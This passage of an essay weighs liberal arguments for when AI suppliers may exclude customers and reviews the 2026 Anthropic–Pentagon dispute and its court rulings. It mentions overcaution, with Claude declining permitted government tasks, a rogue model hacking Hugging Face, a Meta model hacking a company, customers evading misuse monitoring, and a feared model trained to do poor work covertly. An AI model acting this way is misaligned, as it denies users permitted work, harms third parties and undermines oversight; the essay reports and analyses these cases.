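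Nozick would compensate people only for being worse off than is normal. A manufacturer who is barred from using his most profitable process because it is dangerous, but has other profitable ones, would get nothing. A security firm that has to use an ordinary model is in a similar position, as long as its competitors do too. If they all have the restricted model and the firm is losing contracts to them, it looks more like the epileptic who is forbidden to drive in a town where everyone else drives, whom Nozick would compensate.

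This principle applies to prohibitions, and a company that declines to sell something is not prohibiting anything. Nozick would probably say that a supplier owes rejected applicants nothing. But a government that orders suppliers to cut people off, as the US did with foreign nationals in its June 2026 directive, would owe compensation to those it disadvantaged, perhaps by paying a vetted firm to check their systems.

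Nozick also considers risks that become serious only when many people take them. His example is people who punish wrongdoers privately, each by a slightly unreliable method. He says others may limit the total danger, but nobody is entitled to choose who may continue. He suggests that the punishers could use a random procedure to hand out a limited number of permits. AI suppliers, by contrast, choose who gets access. If a supplier has more acceptable applicants than it thinks it can safely admit, it cannot justify choosing the famous ones on grounds of risk alone.

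Nozick allows that people might stop someone's activity because they know it is dangerous, or because they do not know that it is safe. The second reason applies to a firm that refuses monitoring. Refusing does not make the firm dangerous, but it prevents the supplier from finding out whether it is. This uncertainty is a good reason to deny the firm a model that can break into well-protected systems without guidance, though it matters little for a chat product that drafts emails.

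### Fair play

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart suggested another reason in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed the idea in 1964, in a version that Simmons (1979) quotes and examines in *The Principle of Fair Play*. It applies to a just scheme that benefits everyone in it, needs nearly everyone's cooperation and requires some sacrifice from each, but whose benefits people can enjoy without making that sacrifice. On his version, anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part.

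Simmons doubts that a scheme must need nearly everyone's cooperation before it is unfair to break its rules. Suppose neighbours agree not to water their lawns in the evening, to keep up the water pressure, although half of them could water without affecting it. It would still be unfair for one of them to water while the others let their grass go brown.

Customers who accept monitoring are in a somewhat similar scheme. They give up some privacy, partly so the supplier can catch misuse and keep offering the model. A customer who evades the monitoring gets the same model without giving up that privacy.

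Nozick rejected the whole principle. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and assign each of 365 adults, including you, a day to entertain the street. By the time your turn comes, on day 139, you have enjoyed some of the music. He thinks you do not have to give up your day, because you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the work. You might also prefer a different scheme, and taking part in this one would make it harder to change.

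Simmons replies that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have received a benefit without accepting it. Simmons thinks fair play binds only those who accept what a scheme offers, so it would not bind Nozick's listener, who is a bystander.

A firm that applies for a restricted model is asking for the benefit, so it is not a bystander. The supplier can also withhold the model from people who will not contribute, and according to *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, philosophers generally agree that the principle of fair play creates duties for goods that can be withheld in this way. So if the firm got the model and then evaded monitoring, it would be taking advantage of the other customers.

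Before that, though, the firm owes nothing because it has taken nothing. Fair play explains why it cannot insist on having the model without the monitoring, but the firm can fairly turn down both. Nozick's point about different schemes also has some force. A law firm may refuse to let a supplier read its clients' secrets but be willing to admit an outside auditor. It is then offering to do its part in another way, and Simmons's view that burdens should be proportionate to benefits gives the supplier a reason to consider the offer.

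Fair play is a weak argument against people who have signed no contract, such as a rival developer that skips the safety tests others pay for, though that is where it would be most useful. The rival may benefit from other companies' restraint, because fewer accidents mean less public anger at the industry, but it gets that benefit whether it wants it or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* calls such benefits "open" goods, gives national defence as an example, and notes that it is hard to say anyone has accepted them. George Klosko, a political theorist it discusses, thinks that merely receiving a benefit can sometimes create a duty. Even on his view, someone would have to show that the benefit to the rival was large enough.

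The table shows which arguments would give a supplier a reason to exclude.

| Applicant or customer | Intolerance | Harm or risk | Fair play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry that wants to track dissidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer who uses the model to write malware | No | Yes | Yes, if others keep to the limits |
| Applicant for a hacking model who refuses monitoring | No | Yes, since nobody can check the risk | Not before it has the model |
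| Rival that skips safety tests | No | Only if access makes its own models more dangerous | Weakly |
| Customer who campaigns against safety rules but keeps them | No | No | No |

### A basic liberty or a commercial service

Rawls's basic liberties include freedom of speech and conscience, the right to vote and the right to hold personal property. They do not include access to a particular company's AI model, just as authors have no right to the services of any particular printer. But a government that barred an author from every printing press in the country would be restricting her speech, and barring someone from every AI model could come to have a similar effect.

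In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, treats access more like a liberty. He writes that in a liberal democracy people naturally hold all rights and give some up for the common good. Similarly, he thinks, individuals should have their own superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, with restrictions only "when truly required". But the freedom to own something, such as a boat, does not oblige any particular company to sell it. Meta also plans to auction extra computing power, but basic liberties are not distributed by ability to pay.

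The comparison becomes stronger as people come to depend on the models. English common law traditionally required innkeepers to take in any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse, because a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to sleep. If most employers expected staff to work with AI models, a person who lost access to all of them could lose her occupation. A supplier would then need a better reason for closing her account than it needs today.

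Self-defence may reach that point sooner. In 2026 a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models limit cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Zuckerberg cites the incident in favour of open models, and it does show that withholding a capability can hurt the victim of an attack. But the obstacle was limits on particular requests, and a supplier could fix that by giving companies under attack quick access to a restricted model, without giving it to everyone.

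### What suppliers and governments owe

A government has to treat its citizens as equals. If it takes something from one of them, it should say why and let her contest the decision. She cannot go to another supplier instead, because the government's prohibitions apply to every supplier in the country.

Companies have more freedom than governments. A supplier can decline to help with a weapons project because its staff find the work repugnant, but a government that outlawed the project would have to give reasons that citizens who did not share this feeling could accept. The supplier must still keep its contracts and obey anti-discrimination laws. It should also follow its published rules, since customers build businesses around them.

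A supplier owes more than a government does in one respect, because it made the model and profits from each sale. If it has good evidence that a customer plans to attack a hospital, it cannot excuse itself by saying that policing is the government's job. But only the government has a duty to protect everyone in its territory.

These roles get mixed up when a government chooses a company's customers, as the Trump administration did when OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the government made the decision, a rejected customer should have the same protections as if the government, rather than the company, had written to her. A company that is the only supplier of something people need is also rather like a government, which makes its freedom to choose its customers harder to defend.

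### Reasonable disagreement about the risk

Much of the disagreement over safety norms is between people who all want to prevent a catastrophe but differ on how likely one is. Rawls's burdens of judgment explain this well. The evidence is mixed and the worst outcomes have never happened, so people rely on their own experience, which is different for a security engineer than for a civil liberties lawyer.

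*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote, is a good example of reasonable dissent. It says that the malicious part of a phishing email is the page it links to, which the model never sees. The email itself is just an email, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The essay therefore recommends putting most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners. It also recommends judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond existing tools. By this test, it reported that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws.

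That finding probably no longer holds after the hacking results of 2026, though the test itself is still sensible. The essay also grants that suppliers of closed models can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot misuse that no single request would reveal. So someone who agrees with the essay that a model's built-in limits are mostly futile has a reason to accept monitoring.

Reasonable disagreement does not release people from a norm. In Rawls's example, Catholics had to obey an abortion law they thought badly wrong, but they had lost a vote. Nobody votes on a supplier's terms of service, so a supplier cannot tell dissenters to respect the outcome of a fair procedure. Nor can it simply rely on its own estimate of the danger, since applicants lose out if that estimate is too high. The applicants cannot rely on their own estimate either, because underestimating the danger would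 harm other people. Both sides can fairly ask for evidence they can examine.

### The case for wide access

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early case against restricting powerful models, in response to proposals to license their development. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, any more than they can a pen or a computer, so regulators would end up limiting the public to a narrow service while a few companies kept the full model. If AI became very powerful, he thought, those companies could become more powerful than any state. Others would try to steal the models or buy access, and everyone else would be at the mercy of those who had the full models. He compared wide access to universal education and the vote, which elites had also thought too dangerous for ordinary people. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses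 of models, not their development.

Howard's worry about concentrated power is serious, and it applies to more than licensing. A supplier that decides which security firms may have its best hacking model is also choosing who can find the flaws in everyone else's software. His comparison with voting is less convincing. Universal suffrage is safe partly because each vote has so little effect, whereas one person with a capable model might do great damage alone. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But rules about customers' uses would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which no customer had ordered.

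Another common argument for wide access contrasts two futures. In one, whoever builds superintelligence first owns the only such system, and in the other, billions of people have powerful models and keep one another in check. Its proponents say that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century, so anyone who wants restrictions should have to produce extremely strong evidence for them. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who wants to confine AI to one company, but too much to ask of a supplier that turns away a single applicant and serves millions of others. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that the real alternative to unrestricted access is regulation by elected governments.

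Zuckerberg's essay is the fullest recent statement of the case. He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. The only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases she deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, the only person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. He also thinks defenders would have the advantage, because governments and large companies can afford more computing power than criminals can.

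However, lawyers argue before a judge, under rules that both sides have to follow, and no judge oversees a cyberattack. Wide access also gives attackers these tools, and defenders have to repair every system because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired. Wroe doubts that 8.3 billion people with them would settle into a stable balance, given how hard it was for two nuclear powers to find one. Even if they eventually did, he expects a destructive period first, so Zuckerberg may be right about the long run but wrong about the next few years.

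He partly concedes this point, since he does not object to all unequal access. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early, and he accepts that it might need "some period of advantage" in using the most advanced ones. He also suggests that developers help the police identify people who misuse models. It is hard to see how Meta could do much of this while also offering the private mode he promises, in which even Meta could not see what users do.

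On biological weapons, Zuckerberg would rely mainly on controlling dangerous materials and developing cures faster, and would change course if harmful examples emerged. Wroe calls this an exemption from the balance of power and thinks it exposes a weakness in Zuckerberg's argument. This criticism is slightly unfair, since a person can consistently believe that defence works better against hackers than against germs. Waiting for harmful examples is the weaker part of the plan, because the first one could be an epidemic.

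Meta has an interest in the outcome, as it published the essay alongside a new open-weight model. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay also came days after a Meta model hacked another company. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who has the power, when people may not be able to control the systems at all. Distributing a model widely does not make it easier to control. But the companies that prefer restrictions have interests too, and Zuckerberg's warning against developers who keep their best models to themselves is worth taking seriously whoever makes it.

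### When the liberal argument supports exclusion

Liberal principles allow a supplier to exclude applicants who would put others at serious risk, or who refuse every practical way of checking whether they would. The supplier should be able to defend its estimate of that risk to someone who does not share its general outlook on AI. The model also has to add something to what the applicant can already get, or the exclusion will protect nobody. The supplier should withhold no more than it has to. A security firm's refusal to be monitored is a reason to deny it the hacking model, but not the chat product its staff use to write reports.

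A supplier must do more when the applicant depends on access for its livelihood or defence. A supplier that turns away a hospital's security contractor during an attack should help the hospital find a vetted firm that can do the work. If no such firm exists, the supplier should offer the contractor another way to show that it is safe.

Under the same principles, a supplier may not exclude people for their opinions about AI risk, including the opinion that the supplier's own rules are useless. It also may not exclude someone for refusing a norm that has little to do with serious harm, or shut out critics and rivals to keep power in supposedly safer hands. A government may not avoid its own duties by having a company exclude people on its behalf. If a government wants to bar someone from all capable models, it should have to give its reasons and let that person challenge them before an independent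 reviewer.

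## Deciding which norms count and what counts as refusing them

A supplier might send the same rejection email to a customer who wrote malware with a model, an applicant who crossed out the monitoring clause, a company with a foreign owner, and a student who asks many questions about power stations. The supplier suspects each for a different reason, and some of those reasons are much better than others.

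### Four grounds for exclusion

A proven breach means a customer has broken a norm. A declared refusal means an applicant has said she will not accept a condition. Status is a fact about who a person or company is, such as a person's nationality or a company's ownership. Predicted conduct is what the supplier expects someone to do later.

| Ground | Evidence it needs | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it misses | Can the excluded party cure it? |
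|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven breach | Logs, an admission or an audit that ties the act to the customer | Owners of hijacked accounts; testers whose authorised work looks like an attack | Anyone the supplier has not caught yet | Partly, by stopping and repairing the damage |
| Declared refusal | An unsigned clause or a written "no" | Honest people with a good reason, such as a duty of confidentiality | Anyone willing to sign and lie | Yes, by accepting the condition |
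| Status | A passport or a company register | Nearly everyone with that status | Dangerous people with the right passport, or with a front company | Hardly ever for nationality; by a sale for ownership |
| Predicted conduct | Facts that link this applicant to a particular harm | People who merely resemble past offenders | Offenders who look ordinary | Only by offering to let someone check |

A proven breach is the fairest ground for withholding a model, because the customer could have avoided it. But the supplier can act on a breach only after it has happened. The supplier of a chat product can wait for the first phishing email and then close the account, but the first misuse of a model that can break into well-protected systems might shut down a hospital.

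An open refusal to accept safety norms is easy to prove, but denying access on that basis penalises honesty. Someone planning an attack will sign whatever the supplier requires, while a lawyer who objects to the monitoring clause loses access. Signatures protect people only if the supplier can also catch those who lie. If it never checks, the requirement to sign mostly excludes people who are honest about their objections.

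Status is a crude guide to what people will do. The US directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026 applied to Canadian nurses as well as foreign spies, but not to American criminals. A better argument for using status is that someone else may control the applicant. A company's managers can be honest and still have to obey an owner or a government with other plans for the model. This is roughly the reasoning behind Anthropic's ownership rule, and it justifies excluding far fewer people than a rule based on passports would exclude.

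Predictions about how an applicant will behave cover the cases that worry suppliers most, but they can also justify almost any exclusion. Rawls would let citizens restrict an intolerant sect only if they feared it "sincerely and with reason". A supplier can check its own reasons by asking what the applicant could do to prove the prediction wrong. If an audit would be enough, the supplier should allow one, but if nothing she did would count, the supplier is judging her by her status.

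Suppliers often give several reasons for withholding access. For example, OpenAI based its planned break with Cursor on both a change of owner and the new owner's earlier breach. Giving several reasons makes a decision sound stronger, but the excluded company can't tell whether it should change its behaviour, its contract or its shareholders. The supplier should say which reason would be enough on its own to justify the decision, and restore access if that reason turns out to be mistaken.

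### Five tests for a norm

Declared refusal and breach count against someone only if the norm was reasonable. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who keeps failing to make law. He keeps his rules secret, makes them retroactive, commands the impossible and ignores his own rules when he judges cases. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of these ways had made no law at all, so his subjects had nothing to obey. A customer who loses access to a model under a secret or impossible rule has much the same complaint as the king's subjects.

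A supplier should publish a norm before it treats anyone as having broken it. Customers can then plan, and the supplier can't invent a rule to exclude somebody it dislikes. The supplier may still keep its detection methods secret, just as a bank tells customers that it checks for fraud but not which transfers trigger an alert.

People must also be able to comply with the norms. If a supplier demanded that every customer employ twenty security staff, a village clinic could never qualify, however careful it was. The supplier would in effect be excluding small organisations, and if it has a reason to exclude them, it should say so.

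The same norms should apply to everyone who presents the same risk. A supplier can ask more of people who want a hacking model than of people who want help with recipes, but it shouldn't let a famous bank skip an audit it requires of an unknown one.

Two further tests come from the harm principle and from the liberal case against punishing beliefs. Under the first, a norm should name a specific and serious harm. "Do not test systems without their owner's permission" meets this test, but "use the model responsibly" is too vague. A supplier may enforce other rules, such as a ban on sharing passwords, as ordinary contract terms, but it shouldn't call someone dangerous for breaking them.

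Finally, the norm should not cover opinions. A supplier can ask what applicants will do with the model, but not whether they agree with the supplier's views on AI. A supplier could easily break this rule by accident with a condition such as "supports the safe development of AI", which would require it to decide whether a critic of its lobbying qualifies. It can consider statements of intent, such as an applicant's announcement that she will help her clients evade monitoring, because these are about conduct.

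### An outspoken security firm

A hypothetical firm of twelve people breaks into its clients' networks, with permission, to find weak points. Its founder campaigns against AI regulation and calls suppliers' safety rules a performance for journalists. The firm applies for a restricted hacking model and accepts the identity checks, monitoring and quarterly visits from outside auditors.

The firm has broken no norm and refused no condition, and its nationality and ownership are unremarkable. The only remaining reason to withhold the model is a prediction that the firm will break the rules later. An employee of the supplier might argue that people who think rules are silly tend to break them. They may be slightly more likely to, but the firm has agreed to let auditors check whether it complies. It is easier to monitor than a competitor that praises the rules but asks to be audited only once a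 year.

The supplier should give the founder the model even if it then adds a condition that customers must not "undermine public trust in AI safety". Her articles would breach that condition, so the supplier could say it was excluding her for her conduct. But the condition names no specific harm and regulates opinions. If the supplier wrote it after reading her articles, it would also be applying a rule that did not exist when she wrote them.

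The answer changes if she asks to skip an audit because she thinks auditors are a waste of money. She has then refused a condition that passes all five tests, and the supplier can withhold the hacking model until she accepts it. The supplier should do the same to a firm that supports regulation but makes the same request.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

In the most prominent dispute of 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits. Anthropic kept two of them, and the department declared the company a risk to national security and excluded it as a supplier.

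Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military typed and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

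At first the department did not treat the limits as a danger. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

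Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI had changed what a government could do to Americans in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen. For instance, a model can read everyone's public posts, which is far more than a clerk could get through.

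The department said it wanted neither. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The department objected to a company having a say in the matter. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

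The two sides also described the limits differently. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic would have required officials to call it in real time to get an exception. If so, the military's refusal is easy to understand. Amodei said that the limits concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

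### The deadline and the designation

At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat the company as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei publicly replied on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

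President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called it a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering its email.

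OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds like what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limit on weapons to existing law and department policy. Because the department can rewrite its own policy, this clause restricts it less than a flat prohibition would. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, so his word alone is not enough to judge how much OpenAI's terms achieved.

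Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He said the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

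Michael's reasons are of different kinds. Anthropic's insistence on its terms was a declared refusal, which it could have ended by signing. The claim that it might sabotage a model was a prediction. Its hostility in the press was neither, unless it made sabotage more likely, and the memo gave little reason to think it did. A company planning to tamper secretly with a model would be unwise to spend months telling its customer, and then the newspapers, what it objects to.

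On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin later found this hard to reconcile with the memo.

### The ruling in California

Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that a department worried about its chain of command could just stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

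Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Anthropic had presented uncontested evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only its argument that it did not trust Anthropic.

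Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. She held that the government had punished protected speech and had given the company no chance to respond before excluding it. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about how its technology works. She also held that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had cited, a 2010 provision about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military systems. Congress had been thinking of hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had bargained openly.

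That law also requires the Secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress what else he considered. Hegseth asserted the conclusion but described no alternatives, although the department could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

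The government's best argument in this court was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the department acted only when Anthropic refused its terms. The department also kept negotiating after Anthropic went public, which would be odd if it only wanted to punish criticism. Lin answered that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anyone calling it a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth first made the threat after the press reported the dispute.

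She also read a government filing as an admission that the remedy Hegseth had offered Anthropic, signing on 27 February, would not have worked, because the department would still have feared secret changes to the model.

MeriTalk reported that Lin left the department free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, as long as it did so lawfully. She did not order the department to buy anything from the company.

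### The ruling in Washington

The second case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

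On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than the law in California. Under the Act, the risk may come from "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks.

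The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were noble, but wrote that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to decline work that the contract allowed.

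The judges had some evidence that a supplier's limits can interfere with government work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that they cited occasions when Claude had declined government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. Lin's order describes one from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Such refusals give the military a reason to test a model carefully before relying on it, but they are weak evidence that the supplier would tamper with a model.

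Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply-chain risk under this law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading avoids a practical problem with the majority's, which implies that all the leading AI companies manipulate their products, since they all train their models to decline some requests. The majority could answer that the law permits exclusion but doesn't require it, and that officials must still find it necessary. But exclusion would then depend almost entirely on the officials' judgment, which the definition of a risk barely constrains.

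The two courts also disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the department acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. Katsas and his colleague said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, since they were applying another law. That explains why the courts could define a risk differently, but not why they found different causes for the same dispute.

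Both rulings stand for now. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's judgment still blocks the wider measures against Anthropic, so other agencies can buy from it and contractors can use Claude in their other work.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

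*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

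A Trump-aligned think tank also urged the full court to let the ruling stand, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If those warnings are correct, they apply to OpenAI's models as much as to Anthropic's. Using them against Anthropic, the one company that voiced them, would penalise it for its opinion.

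### Two norms and no agreed authority

Each side thought the other had rejected a legitimate norm. Anthropic's norm was that nobody should use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human control. The department's norm was that a supplier must not restrict what the armed forces may lawfully do. The department could call this a safety norm too, since soldiers may die if a model refuses an instruction in battle.

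Both sides fall short on some of the five tests. Anthropic's limits had been in its military terms from the start, and a ban on autonomous killing names a serious harm. "Mass surveillance" is vaguer, because the term sets no threshold for how many people the government has to watch. Hegseth's rule came later, but Anthropic had months of warning, and on paper the rule applied to every vendor. It named no particular harm and covered every limit a supplier might want, including sensible ones. The rule did not mention opinions, but if Lin is right, the department punished them when it enforced the rule.

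These tests show whether a norm is fair to the people who have to follow it, but not who is entitled to make it. If the department has the authority to decide which lawful uses a supplier must allow, then Anthropic refused a valid condition, but if a supplier may decide what it sells, then the department refused one. Saying that either of them rejects safety norms therefore assumes an answer about who is entitled to set the terms.

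### The case for elected government

If a company can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it has acquired a public power that nobody gave it. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the army. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to the next supplier's. Its chief executive could forbid the use of his model to defend a particular ally, or withdraw it during a war because he dislikes the president.

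A military that buys from ten suppliers might have to work under ten lists of forbidden uses. An officer planning an evacuation under fire should not have to remember which company objected to what, let alone call one for an exception. Governments also know things about threats that they can't tell suppliers, so a company may forbid a use without understanding what depends on it.

This is a strong argument against letting suppliers control the army, but a weaker one for punishing those who decline to supply it. Elected government also includes Congress. People who lose a vote can be obliged to obey a law they think is wrong, but Hegseth's rule was a memorandum from his own department, not a law. Congress had told him to look for less intrusive measures before using the law he cited in California, and Lin found no sign that he had. The "all lawful uses" standard also depends on the law keeping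 up with the technology, which Amodei doubted.

### The case for a supplier's right to decline

A manufacturer usually knows best how its product fails, so customers, including the military, should listen when it warns them about the product's limits. Anthropic's limit on weapons was partly a warning of this kind, based on its own training and testing. Its limit on surveillance was more of a moral judgment, in which the company has no special expertise.

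Anthropic doesn't need authority over the military to refuse to help it, because a refusal doesn't stop the military from doing anything and the government can hire someone else. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them.

That freedom is worth little if a company loses its other customers by using it. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had expressed doubts about working with it. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

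A company's right to decline depends on the customer having another supplier. If one company had the only model that could defend the country's power grid, or if all suppliers imposed the same limit, declining would amount to a veto. The Defense Production Act exists for situations like this. To use it, the government would at least have to say openly that it was compelling a company to help, instead of calling the company a saboteur.

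A supplier that sells with conditions also has to disclose them to the customer. The department would have been right to fear a company that accepted "all lawful uses" and then secretly trained its model to do poor work on surveillance. Anthropic told the department what it would not permit, and the department was entitled to buy elsewhere. It could also reasonably tell contractors not to build the department's systems on a model whose terms it had rejected. But it went well beyond that when it labelled the company a threat to national security and ordered unrelated businesses to shun it.

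Congress could settle much of the disagreement by legislating on the two uses. If it prohibited them, Anthropic's clause would add little to the law, so the department could sign it without giving anything up. If it explicitly authorised them, Anthropic could still refuse to allow them, but it could no longer argue that the law was out of date.

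## Vetting applicants for restricted models

Most applicants for a restricted model are strangers to the supplier, unlike the US military, which had worked with Anthropic for more than a year before they fell out. These applicants have not broken or refused a norm, so the supplier has to predict what they will do, and its prediction depends heavily on the evidence it collects.

### How the schemes began

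Anthropic at first picked the members of Project Glasswing itself. It announced the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It looked for organisations where an attacker compromising their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not specify.

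OpenAI took applications from the start of Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched on 5 February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but did not disclose how many it had already admitted. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which declines fewer security requests and can help check a program for malware without its source code.

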